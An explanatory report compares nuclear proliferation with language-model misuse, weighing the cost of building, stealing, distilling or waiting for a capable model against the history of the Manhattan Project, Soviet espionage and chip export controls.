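# The nuclear analogy for language-model misuse, and why building a capability differs from stealing it

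## What is compared when AI is likened to the bomb

The nuclear analogy compares advanced artificial intelligence, especially the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, with nuclear weapons. Writers use it to convey how much harm AI might do, to describe the rivalry between the United States and China, and to argue for treaties, inspectors and export bans. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, noted that analysts have also likened AI to electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but judged that the nuclear analogy appears to have won out.

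Part of the analogy is the fear that a terrorist group, a criminal gang or a hostile government will get hold of a capable model, much as they might get hold of a bomb, and use it to help make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. A state building its first bomb and a company building a frontier model (one of the most advanced models of its day) both have to spend a great deal of money. Stealing one costs a different amount, and a thief who takes a model gets something quite different from a thief who takes a bomb.

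A related debate is about the use of AI together with nuclear weapons. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July 2026 and warned of an "AI-nuke nexus" that was eroding human control over existential decisions. This worry does not depend on any similarity between the two technologies.

### The basic terms

Nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and a model that helps a student understand a virology paper might also help someone who wants to cause harm understand it. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it. In nuclear affairs those actors have nearly always been states, but in the AI debate they may also be companies, gangs or individuals.

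Every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, one form of uranium, and is the slow and costly step in making a uranium bomb.

A language model produces text, including computer code, by predicting what should come next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers. A developer produces these numbers through training, which is done once for each model, at great cost, on many specialised chips. Running the finished model is called inference, and it costs little per use. Training and inference both need compute, the field's word for chips and processing power. The weights are a computer file, and anyone who has the file and enough compute can run the model. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

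The two technologies already differ here. Someone who steals a kilogram of uranium takes it from its owner and cannot turn it into two, but a stolen file stays on its owner's computers and the thief can copy it again.

The word "safeguards" has a different meaning in each field. In the nuclear field it means inspecting and accounting for nuclear material, while for language models it means measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

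### Who draws the comparison, and for what purpose

The earliest studies looked at the years between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible in theory and tried to control or prevent it. Researchers who expected AI to match or surpass human ability thought they were in a similar position. Katja Grace's 2015 study followed the physicist Leó Szilárd, who urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret and alerted policymakers to the danger. According to the summary by Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Grace found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best, though his efforts probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of where their work could lead. Toby Ord wrote in 2022 about the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first American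 bombs. Because Soviet spies got through its security, he rejected plans to put off AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. He argued that ideas would leak, rivals would be close behind, and little time would remain.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's 2021 study covers the years from 1944 to 1951, when powerful people seriously discussed giving up the new nuclear technology. Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations, an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed amid Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. These studies deal mainly with inventors and governments leading a race, and only Ord's has much to do with what a spy can steal.

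Heads of AI laboratories have preferred a later piece of nuclear history, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said the world would probably eventually need a similar agency to inspect and test any AI effort above a set level of capability or compute. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, pointed to the IAEA in 2025 after an interviewer asked whether he feared ending up like J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who came to regret the bomb he had helped to make. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, recounted the exchange and objected that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Altman returned to the idea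 in Delhi in February 2026, saying that such a body would have to respond rapidly to changing circumstances, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*.

Others have used the same history to argue for speed. Gibbons cites a congressional commission on China, which in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, who in February 2025 called the present race "Manhattan Project 2". Alexander Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, wrote in 2023 of an Oppenheimer moment and concluded that the United States should press on because its adversaries would. Center for Data Innovation's *No, We Aren’t in an Oppenheimer Moment for AI* (2023) argued that his conclusion was reasonable but the analogy was flawed. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*,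 an opinion piece of December 2026, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the Manhattan Project, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility.

In January 2026, the US government was moving to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 processors to China. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called this crazy and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in an interview. His premise, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), was that the United States is many years ahead of China in making chips.

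Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the comparison in April during a tense interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*). He called it "lunacy" and "a lousy analogy" (NDTV, *Lunacy Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's Nukes To North Korea AI Chip*). In May he argued that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI), and that he recommends them to his own family but would recommend an atomic bomb to nobody (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*).

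Huang is right that a chip is not a weapon, and most of what people do with chips is harmless. But Amodei's case for a ban depends on the chip being a scarce input that a rival cannot soon make for itself. In that respect, a chip is more like equipment for enriching uranium, which is much less frightening than a warhead in North Korea. Both men have a commercial interest in the question. Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, although, as Semafor pointed out, Nvidia is also a major investor in Anthropic.

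Amodei has also made nuclear comparisons for other purposes. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) grouped AI with nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution as a technology that changes the whole policy landscape. On 30 November he published an essay asking Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors. He compared the wait to a control rod, the part of a reactor that keeps the chain reaction under control, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The essay also supported three bills to tighten export restrictions on chips and other advanced technology, The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported.

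Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, also compared AI incidents to reactor accidents that autumn. According to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026), a Hungarian report of his interview with the Guardian, he likened the summer's incidents with AI agents to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and said the AI equivalent of Chernobyl, still to come, might be a worldwide power cut or a week-long collapse of the payment system. Reactor comparisons fit cases in which an operator loses control of its own machine, but they are little help with misuse, because the explosion at Chernobyl did not involve theft.

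### A review of 43 works

Hatz, of Uppsala University, studied how scholars use the comparison. She ran keyword searches of two large citation databases, a preprint server and the open web, then searched the reference lists of the works she found. She included works that mainly aimed to provide insight into AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging seriously with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendation, and works that only proposed extending existing treaties to particular military uses of AI. She sorted the remaining 43 works by the problem they address.

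The studies of Szilárd, the Manhattan Project and the Baruch Plan belong to her category on the early years of a transformative technology. Works on international security draw on deterrence theory and the control of nuclear materials. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, recasts mutual assured destruction as a threat against rivals' AI projects. A mathematical model in the same category combines an arms race with a patent race. In it, spending on safety can raise the risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Works on international institutions mostly consider the IAEA and arms-control treaties as possible models, and identify verification as the main difficulty.

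The last category, domestic safety regulation, draws lessons from nuclear power stations and from industries such as aviation. It covers liability law, incident reporting, and the rule that a developer must show that its risks are below a fixed threshold before going ahead. Hatz finds this literature quite optimistic, which is unsurprising because it compares one regulated industry with another and doesn't involve the bomb.

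Critics of the analogy, in Hatz's account, return to a handful of differences:

- Nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI is general-purpose and has uses across the whole economy. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, are among those who press this point.
- AI is software, and software is harder to detect and monitor than nuclear material.
- Private companies lead its development, where states controlled the early bomb.
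- AI changes fast, and nobody can say with confidence where it is going.
- Experts and governments disagree about the risks, and no event has settled the matter as Hiroshima did in 1945.

Some of these differences matter more than others for misuse. The lack of an event like Hiroshima makes an AI treaty harder to negotiate but doesn't affect what a thief can steal, whereas the fact that AI is software affects it directly. Hatz reports a related point from Girish Sastry and colleagues, who in 2024 examined whether governments could control AI chips as they control uranium. Chips are harder to find because they aren't radioactive. Releasing a trained model's weights also has no direct nuclear parallel, so the capability might spread even if a government controlled the hardware well.

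Hatz's central finding is that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons weaken the analogy less than critics suppose, because scholars mostly draw concepts, warnings and encouragement from the nuclear case rather than using it as a template. Concepts such as deterrence and stability help them describe a strategic situation precisely, even where it differs from the Cold War. One warning comes from the failure of the Baruch Plan, which suggests that rivals will reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Scholars also find encouragement in the history, because a proposal for international control of a technology sounds less outlandish once readers know that Niels Bohr put one to Churchill and Roosevelt. Hatz argues that these uses don't require the close similarity that copying a policy would, and that a nuclear policy that would plainly fail for AI is still instructive.

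Her evidence supports a claim about how scholars use the analogy more strongly than the claim that they use it well. She included works that drew lessons from a nuclear case and excluded those that discussed the analogy without doing so, which must have removed some of the literature that dismisses it. Her sample therefore consists of scholars who found the comparison useful, so it will contain many uses for it.

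### How much likeness an argument needs

The defence still has a good deal of truth in it, because different uses of the analogy commit a writer to different claims. Someone who asks whether AI has an equivalent of fissile material, some scarce input that inspectors could count, has not claimed that it does, and the question is worth asking even if the answer is no. Someone who says that governments should ration chips because they ration fissile material has made an argument, and it fails if chips and fissile material differ in the respect that made rationing work. A comparison that justifies a policy therefore needs more similarity than one that suggests a question, and the similarity must be in the features that the policy depends on. AI and nuclear technology may both be transformative and dual-use, and both may have begun in scientific breakthroughs, but a government cannot infer from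 those similarities whether an export ban will keep a capability out of someone's hands.

By this standard, Hatz's category of warnings depends more on similarity than her defence suggests. The lesson from the Baruch Plan holds for AI only if today's rivals would be as suspicious of an American proposal as the Soviet Union was. That is plausible, but it is a claim of similarity that needs defending. Ord's lesson about leaks likewise assumes that secrets leak from an AI company at roughly the rate they leaked from Los Alamos. Ord cautions that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the sample consists of one case. The warning that an "IAEA for AI" would struggle is better supported, because it rests on facts about software, and critics used the nuclear case only to decide which facts to examine.

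Another reason for care is that people have drawn different lessons from the Manhattan Project in the past few years: that the United States should race, that it should keep safety research well ahead of the technology, and that scientists should think hard about what they are building. Since the analogy fits all of these policies, it cannot have been the reason for choosing any one of them. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that examines seven such comparisons, argues that no precedent matches AI across the fifty or more dimensions that matter for governance, and that relying on a single one leads to blind spots and overconfidence. It recommends using several analogies. Another remedy is to keep the bomb analogy and break it into parts small enough to check.

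### An actor's cost, term by term

For misuse, the relevant part of the comparison is how hard it is for a given actor to reach the point of doing harm. The formula below helps sort the evidence on this. It is not an established model, and it does not come from any of the works above.

**actor's cost = the cheapest of (build, steal, extract, wait) + remaining work**

The four items in brackets are acquisition routes, or ways to obtain a capability. Remaining work is what the actor must still do after obtaining the capability to be able to cause harm.

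| Route | For a bomb | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Produce fissile material and make a weapon from it | Train a model |
| Steal | Take secrets, material or a finished weapon | Copy the file of weights |
| Extract by querying | No counterpart | Put many questions to a model and train another on its answers, a practice known as distillation |
| Wait for an open release | No close counterpart: no government offers warheads to all comers | Download an open-weight model once one is good enough |

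A comparison between building a capability and stealing it has to hold the capability fixed. The capability might be a single working bomb, or a model good enough to help with one particular harmful task, which need not be the best model available. The comparison includes money, time, skill and the risk of getting caught, so the result is seldom a figure in dollars. It also depends on the actor, since theft may be easy for an intelligence service but impossible for a small group.

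Suppose, using invented numbers, that building costs an actor 1,000, extraction 80, theft 50 and waiting 10, and that the remaining work costs 5. The formula gives a total of 15, the cost of waiting plus the remaining work. Doubling the cost of building leaves that total unchanged, because this actor was never going to build, so controlling the inputs to building achieves nothing. If the remaining work instead costs 5,000, the total is 5,010, and closing every route except building would raise it only to 6,000. The actor's main obstacle is then the remaining work, which lies outside the model.

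The work that remains after someone acquires a capability depends on the route they took, so strictly one should add the effort of acquiring it to the remaining work for each route, then pick the smallest total. A group that steals the drawings of a bomb still needs fissile material, which a group that steals a finished weapon already has. Someone who downloads a model's weights must find the compute to run them, and someone who has distilled a copy may have a weaker model than the original. Gibbons touches on this remaining work when she observes that a model does harm downstream, through people who use it maliciously, whereas a nuclear weapon does harm directly.

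The disagreement between Amodei and Huang looks easier to resolve in these terms. A ban on chip exports makes building a model more expensive. It also makes a stolen model harder to use, since the thief needs chips to run it. But it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model file. How closely the ban resembles keeping nuclear technology from North Korea depends on which route to the capability is cheapest for the buyer, which is an empirical question.

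Each following section covers one term, for both bombs and models. The first is about building. Later sections cover theft, first of nuclear secrets and materials and then of model weights; extraction by querying; the falling prices and open releases that reward an actor who waits; and the remaining work. The report then turns to the chance of detection, which is a risk on every route.

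## What it takes to build a bomb or train a frontier model

A state building a bomb and a company training a model both process a raw input with very expensive machinery. In theory, the stages match fairly well.

| Stage | Bomb | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Uranium ore | Text, computer code and other data |
| Machinery | Enrichment plants, or reactors and the plants that extract plutonium from their fuel | Data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips |
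| What the machinery produces | Fissile material | Weights |
| Research | Finding a design that will explode | Experiments with data and training methods, to find what deserves a full-sized run |
| Finishing | Making the weapon's parts and assembling them | Further training that turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant |
| A second copy | More fissile material, and another weapon made from it | A copy of the file |

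For the bomb, the machinery dwarfs every other expense. For a model it is usually the largest item too, but salaries come close.

### Factories for fissile material

By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $1.89 billion, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The uranium enrichment site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost $1.19 billion, and the plutonium production site at Hanford, Washington, cost another $390 million. Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs, cost $74 million, or 4 per cent of the total.

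In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) estimated that the project cost about $30 billion in 2012 dollars and that some 80 per cent of this went on the plants for producing fissile material. Nearly three-quarters of the total was recorded as "plant" rather than "operations", which he takes to mean construction and other one-off costs. The United States was paying for a system that could go on making bombs. The average cost of the first four devices, which Brookings put at $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a fifth. Wellerstein found that nobody had really kept track of that cost.

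The Manhattan Project spent some of its money on parallel methods because it didn't know which would work. It built three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, each using a different method, as well as the plutonium works at Hanford. It also paid for heavy-water plants as a backup, in case the graphite in the Hanford reactors proved unsuitable. A country that starts now knows what works and can choose one method.

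The workforce was divided as unevenly as the budget. Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data (2013), that the whole project employed around 130,000 people and Los Alamos a couple of thousand at most. He thinks this explains why Germany came nowhere near a bomb. German physicists were wrong about several things but not far behind in their understanding, which Germany never came close to turning into industrial production. People remember the bomb as a feat of physics partly because the physics was the easiest part to declassify, and official accounts left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of the plants.

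### The Nth Country Experiment

If the factories were the hard part, a country with a few good physicists should be able to design a bomb long before it can make the material for one. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to test whether a few capable physicists unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified sources, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The experiment's name came from intelligence analysts, who had worried about which country would be the fourth to get the bomb and, after France tested one in 1960, began to worry about the "Nth".

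The National Security Archive (2025), a group in Washington that publishes declassified government documents, has posted heavily redacted copies of the surviving reports. Livermore chose two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. Their task was to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, meaning that even a few such weapons would give a small nation some influence in foreign affairs.

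They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers for their calculations, but they had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the monitoring committee only in writing, because the laboratory feared that a look of surprise from someone who knew the answer would show them they were on the right track.

The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, and it took three. The physicists designed a plutonium bomb but built no part of it. Their design reached the stage of a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, and they learned the result only after their final briefing at Livermore. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited their report, then told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

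The report also estimated the imaginary country's costs, and their proportions resemble those of the Manhattan Project. C. R. Henry, who wrote the cost appendix, named plutonium production as the major expense. A typical estimate was $60 million for the reactor and processing plants, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. The design had taken about three person-years.

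Most countries and groups would find the task harder than these three did. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not, because these were in the top quartile of Americans with physics doctorates. They also knew a bomb was possible, which the scientists at Los Alamos had not known, and they could use two decades of published research. They assumed their country already had laboratories and a weapons factory. Nobody tried to make the device, so the experiment could not test tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down.

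Censors have removed the conclusions about how practicable the design was, so outsiders have to rely on the laboratory's word that it would have worked. Even so, this is good evidence that by the 1960s design secrecy was a weak barrier for a competent state. It is weaker evidence about terrorists. Selden later said that a terrorist group could certainly do it if it had real technical skill and a lot of resources, but those are demanding conditions. The National Security Archive still ranks access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to proliferation.

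### What a training run costs

The largest models learn from tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), in runs that can last more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The chips process this text in batches. For each batch, the training software compares the model's predictions with the actual text, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve its next predictions. Before the full-sized run, developers do many smaller ones to find out which data and methods are worth using. Afterwards, they train the model further to follow instructions or reason through problems.

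Published figures for the cost vary enormously, mainly because they cover different parts of this work. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts the value that the chips lose during the final training run, plus electricity. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million, the most expensive runs publicly announced at the time. But buying the hardware that trained GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million. A company that trains many models can spread that sum over all of them, whereas a newcomer has to find the whole amount or rent the chips.

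Estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high on average. The gap is wider for Gemini Ultra. IBTimes Singapore's *AI Inference Costs Redefine Enterprise Budgets* quotes around $192 million from Stanford's AI Index, more than six times the figure above. Google designs its own chips, and Cottier and colleagues priced them partly by what they cost to make. A rental price includes the owner's profit, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

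The final training run is also only part of the work. Including experiments and failed attempts raises the hardware cost of GPT-4 from roughly $40 million to $90 million. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of the whole development of four models, and energy for only 2 to 6 per cent. These figures are rough because the researchers had to guess from lists of contributors how much each person worked. The lists had 284 names for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini. The researchers also left out the cost of acquiring data and of the data-centre buildings, so the true totals are probably higher.

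They found that the cost of a frontier run had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and at that rate it would reach a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The most expensive run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, the research institute where Cottier works, puts it at $490 million, compared with about $310 million on the earlier trend. Epoch calculated the cost in two ways, from rental prices and from depreciation plus electricity, but both use the same estimate of how long the chips ran, which relies on vague public statements by xAI.

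In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Poleg's chart of Epoch's data in *The price of the frontier* showed that costs had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Developers have probably paid for bigger runs since then, but outsiders have little information about them. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their most demanding models, the amount of training data or the length of the run.

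Company budgets are more informative, and much larger. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of investor documents, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. A minority of that went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data, so much of the money, as at Oak Ridge, was spent finding out what works. Epoch AI found the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

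Spending has grown quickly since then. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. These company-wide totals also include the cost of running models for customers. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front. That is more than the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars, but after adjusting for inflation since 2012, the Manhattan Project was probably more expensive.

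These sums are what it costs to have one of the best models in the world. Someone content with last year's best can pay far less, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. According to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice and runs a podcast on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that rivalled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for $6 million. That figure should be compared with GPT-4's $40 million rather than with a company's whole research budget, but it is still a small fraction of what people had assumed such a model must cost.

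### Which input is scarce

A developer needs data, staff, algorithms and chips, and could run short of any of them. Some leading researchers say the stock of good human-written text is already exhausted. One set of projections cited by Stanford HAI estimates that it will run out between 2026 and 2032, and there is still no firm evidence that artificial text can fully replace it in the main stage of training. But a shortage of text affects every developer. Much of it is on the public internet, where a government cannot easily keep it from a rival.

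Skilled staff are scarce and expensive, but they change employers and take what they know with them. Algorithms spread through these moves and through published papers. Fissile material is different because a state can lock it up and count it.

Chips come closest, because so few companies can make them. Nvidia's chips supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, by Stanford HAI's count, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all leading chips, whoever designs them. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. The buyers are concentrated as well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the computing power of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, out of a world total that Stanford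 HAI puts at 17.1 million.

### Are chips the uranium of AI?

Klyman and Piliero criticize the nuclear analogy but agree that both technologies need finite physical inputs, fissile material for bombs and advanced chips for frontier models. They conclude that governments can limit who builds these models, though not who gets hold of them later.

China's experience suggests that a chip shortage holds developers back. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China and makes about 50 times as much, according to an 80,000 Hours episode that attributes the gap largely to export controls. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and since December 2024 American rules have also barred sales of the very fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could use Chinese-made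 memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026. For the rest it depended on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes. The episode's host wants AI development to slow down, and her argument depends on the controls working, so her figures deserve some caution, but the evidence still points fairly clearly to the shortage slowing China down.

In their AI Frontiers commentary, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz reject the nuclear comparison because of excludability, the extent to which someone can restrict access to a resource. They describe the nuclear non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, and a cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but they argue that AI has no such input. Compute comes closest, but smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a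 large scale, Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed.

Fissile material is scarce mainly because the plants that produce it are hard to build and run. Kahn and Horowitz say that nuclear technology depends on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, which makes uranium sound more special than it is. In the Manhattan Project's accounts, raw materials for the whole programme, mostly uranium, came to about 5 per cent of the cost, against some 80 per cent for the plants that processed them. Advanced chips are scarce for much the same reason as fissile material, so the closest counterpart to an enrichment plant is TSMC's factory or ASML's machine. A government that wants to ration something would do better to start there than with the finished chip.

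Finished chips are harder to ration because so many people have good reasons to buy them. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so suppliers can sell it reactor fuel on condition that it does no enrichment of its own. Chips have no such dividing line, so regulators have to set a performance limit instead, and buyers buy chips just below it. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards to use for AI. The cards were designed mostly for gaming and fell just under the limit.

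Other chips are smuggled in. One network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. That is a small fraction of the cost of a $38 billion data centre, but it is a fifth of the $800 million that GPT-4's hardware would have cost to buy, and newer chips provide more computing power for the same money. Smuggling on this scale hardly affects the race to build the best model, but it could greatly help someone who needs only an adequate one. Enforcement can reduce smuggling. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

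The argument from better algorithms is harder to judge. In its favour, Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), because its developers selected and cleaned their data carefully. Against it, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives reasons to doubt that a laboratory with few chips can catch up by copying other people's innovations. MiniMax and Z.ai can read the same papers as everyone else, yet they use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A laboratory with plenty of chips can also copy ideas from one with few and use them on a larger scale.

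These two pieces of evidence are compatible. A clever method lowers the cost of reaching a given level of ability for everybody, so it helps a developer aiming for that level much more than one trying to overtake a richer rival. Chips are therefore more like uranium when great powers compete than when a small group needs a model of fixed ability.

A state with a sixteenth of the fissile material it needs for a bomb cannot build one, but a country short of computing power can still train capable models. China has about a sixteenth of America's computing power, and its best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Researchers would expect a lag of about 13 months based on compute alone, and 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to distillation. Kahn and Horowitz argue that even an old and crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world,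 while the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

They do allow that export controls give the controlling country time before others catch up, and 80,000 Hours, which argues for the controls, agrees. The remaining disagreement is largely about how long that takes. The evidence suggests that China would take months to catch up at the frontier. A criminal gang was never going to train a frontier model, so the controls matter to it mainly if it needs a lot of chips to run somebody else's.

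Even without smuggling, hardware controls would be limited, as Sastry and his colleagues saw, because a model's weights can spread once somebody releases them. Chips are used to make a model but are not part of it, whereas a bomb contains its fissile material.

Chinese developers already take advantage of this by renting chips, which is their biggest channel of access. American rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but do not stop those companies from using the same chips in a data centre abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data, because sending that much over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train their model there and fly home with the weights.

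## What thieves gained from nuclear secrets and materials

Nuclear thieves have seldom got away with anything as complete as the finished model that the engineers who flew to Malaysia hoped to carry home. "Stealing the bomb" can mean stealing information, fissile material or a working weapon, and these leave the thief with very different amounts of work. Spies stole a huge amount of information in the 1940s, and smugglers have taken small quantities of material since the 1990s. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a weapon.

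### Fuchs and the Soviet copy

Soviet intelligence collected thousands of pages of documents on atomic research. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that in 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet atomic programme, put the latest documents he had reviewed at about 3,000 pages. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a collection of passages from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, includes a recollection by the physicist Yakov Terletsky, who after the war joined the department that handled atomic espionage. He found about 10,000 pages in its safes, most of them classified American reports.

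The best-placed source was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who joined the British programme in 1941 and worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 to August 1946. In October 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Earlier reports, some of them probably his, may have mattered more. Soviet scientists learned from them in March 1943 that a reactor could run on natural uranium, which they had wrongly ruled out, and that it would produce plutonium, a second possible material for a bomb.

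Ord says espionage is usually estimated to have saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Rhodes puts it at two, mainly because the programme learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, gave the spies less credit. He said Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the experimental work, because his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Khariton had his team's reputation to consider, but his account fits fairly well with the estimates, since the stolen papers kept the programme from spending years on the wrong approaches but did not spare it the work of developing a bomb.

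In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi, MacKenzie describes how the Soviet Union copied the American atomic bomb. Khariton and a few trusted colleagues already had their own design, but decided that copying the American one would be safer. Khariton requested 70 people and was asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. In 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as his deputy, because the scientists knew too little about mass production. Even though Stalin gave the project enormous priority, the copy took four years from the arrival of Fuchs's documents, slightly longer than the original Manhattan Project.

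Much of that effort went into building an atomic industry, and a description of the finished bomb was of limited use for that. The Soviet Union was also short of uranium. According to Ord, Kurchatov believed that uranium seized in defeated Germany brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year. If the lack of a reactor was delaying the bomb, the seized uranium saved about as much time as the lower estimate for all the spying.

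### Skills that nobody wrote down

Even good drawings leave out a lot. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that making a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, which, like the ability to ride a bicycle, nobody learns from a textbook. Someone who copies a diagram must still learn the tacit knowledge from a person who has it or work it out again, which may be as hard as it was the first time.

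Some of their evidence comes from the early days of Los Alamos. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave the first recruits five lectures that already contained the basic idea of the bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised his friend Edward Teller not to join, because he thought designing the weapon would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plans for the laboratory called for a staff of about 40, but less than three years later it had some 3,000 technical staff. Some were there because the laboratory had taken on plutonium purification, but the two researchers wrote in The Independent that many were doing engineering work the physicists had underestimated.

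MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories on unclassified matters. The designers had always had the world's fastest computers, and their programs ran to as many as a million lines, but they relied on judgement as well as calculation. One thought that the programs accounted for 95 per cent of the physics at best, and sometimes for only half. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual explosion came within 25 per cent of it. They said a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One man tried to write down what he knew in a classified textbook but gave up. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from fifty to seventy.

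The factories depended on judgement too. Parts picked up nicks and scratches during manufacture, and testing or discarding every one would have cost too much. Designers at Livermore therefore reviewed 150 to 200 reports a month for each type of weapon and decided which flaws mattered.

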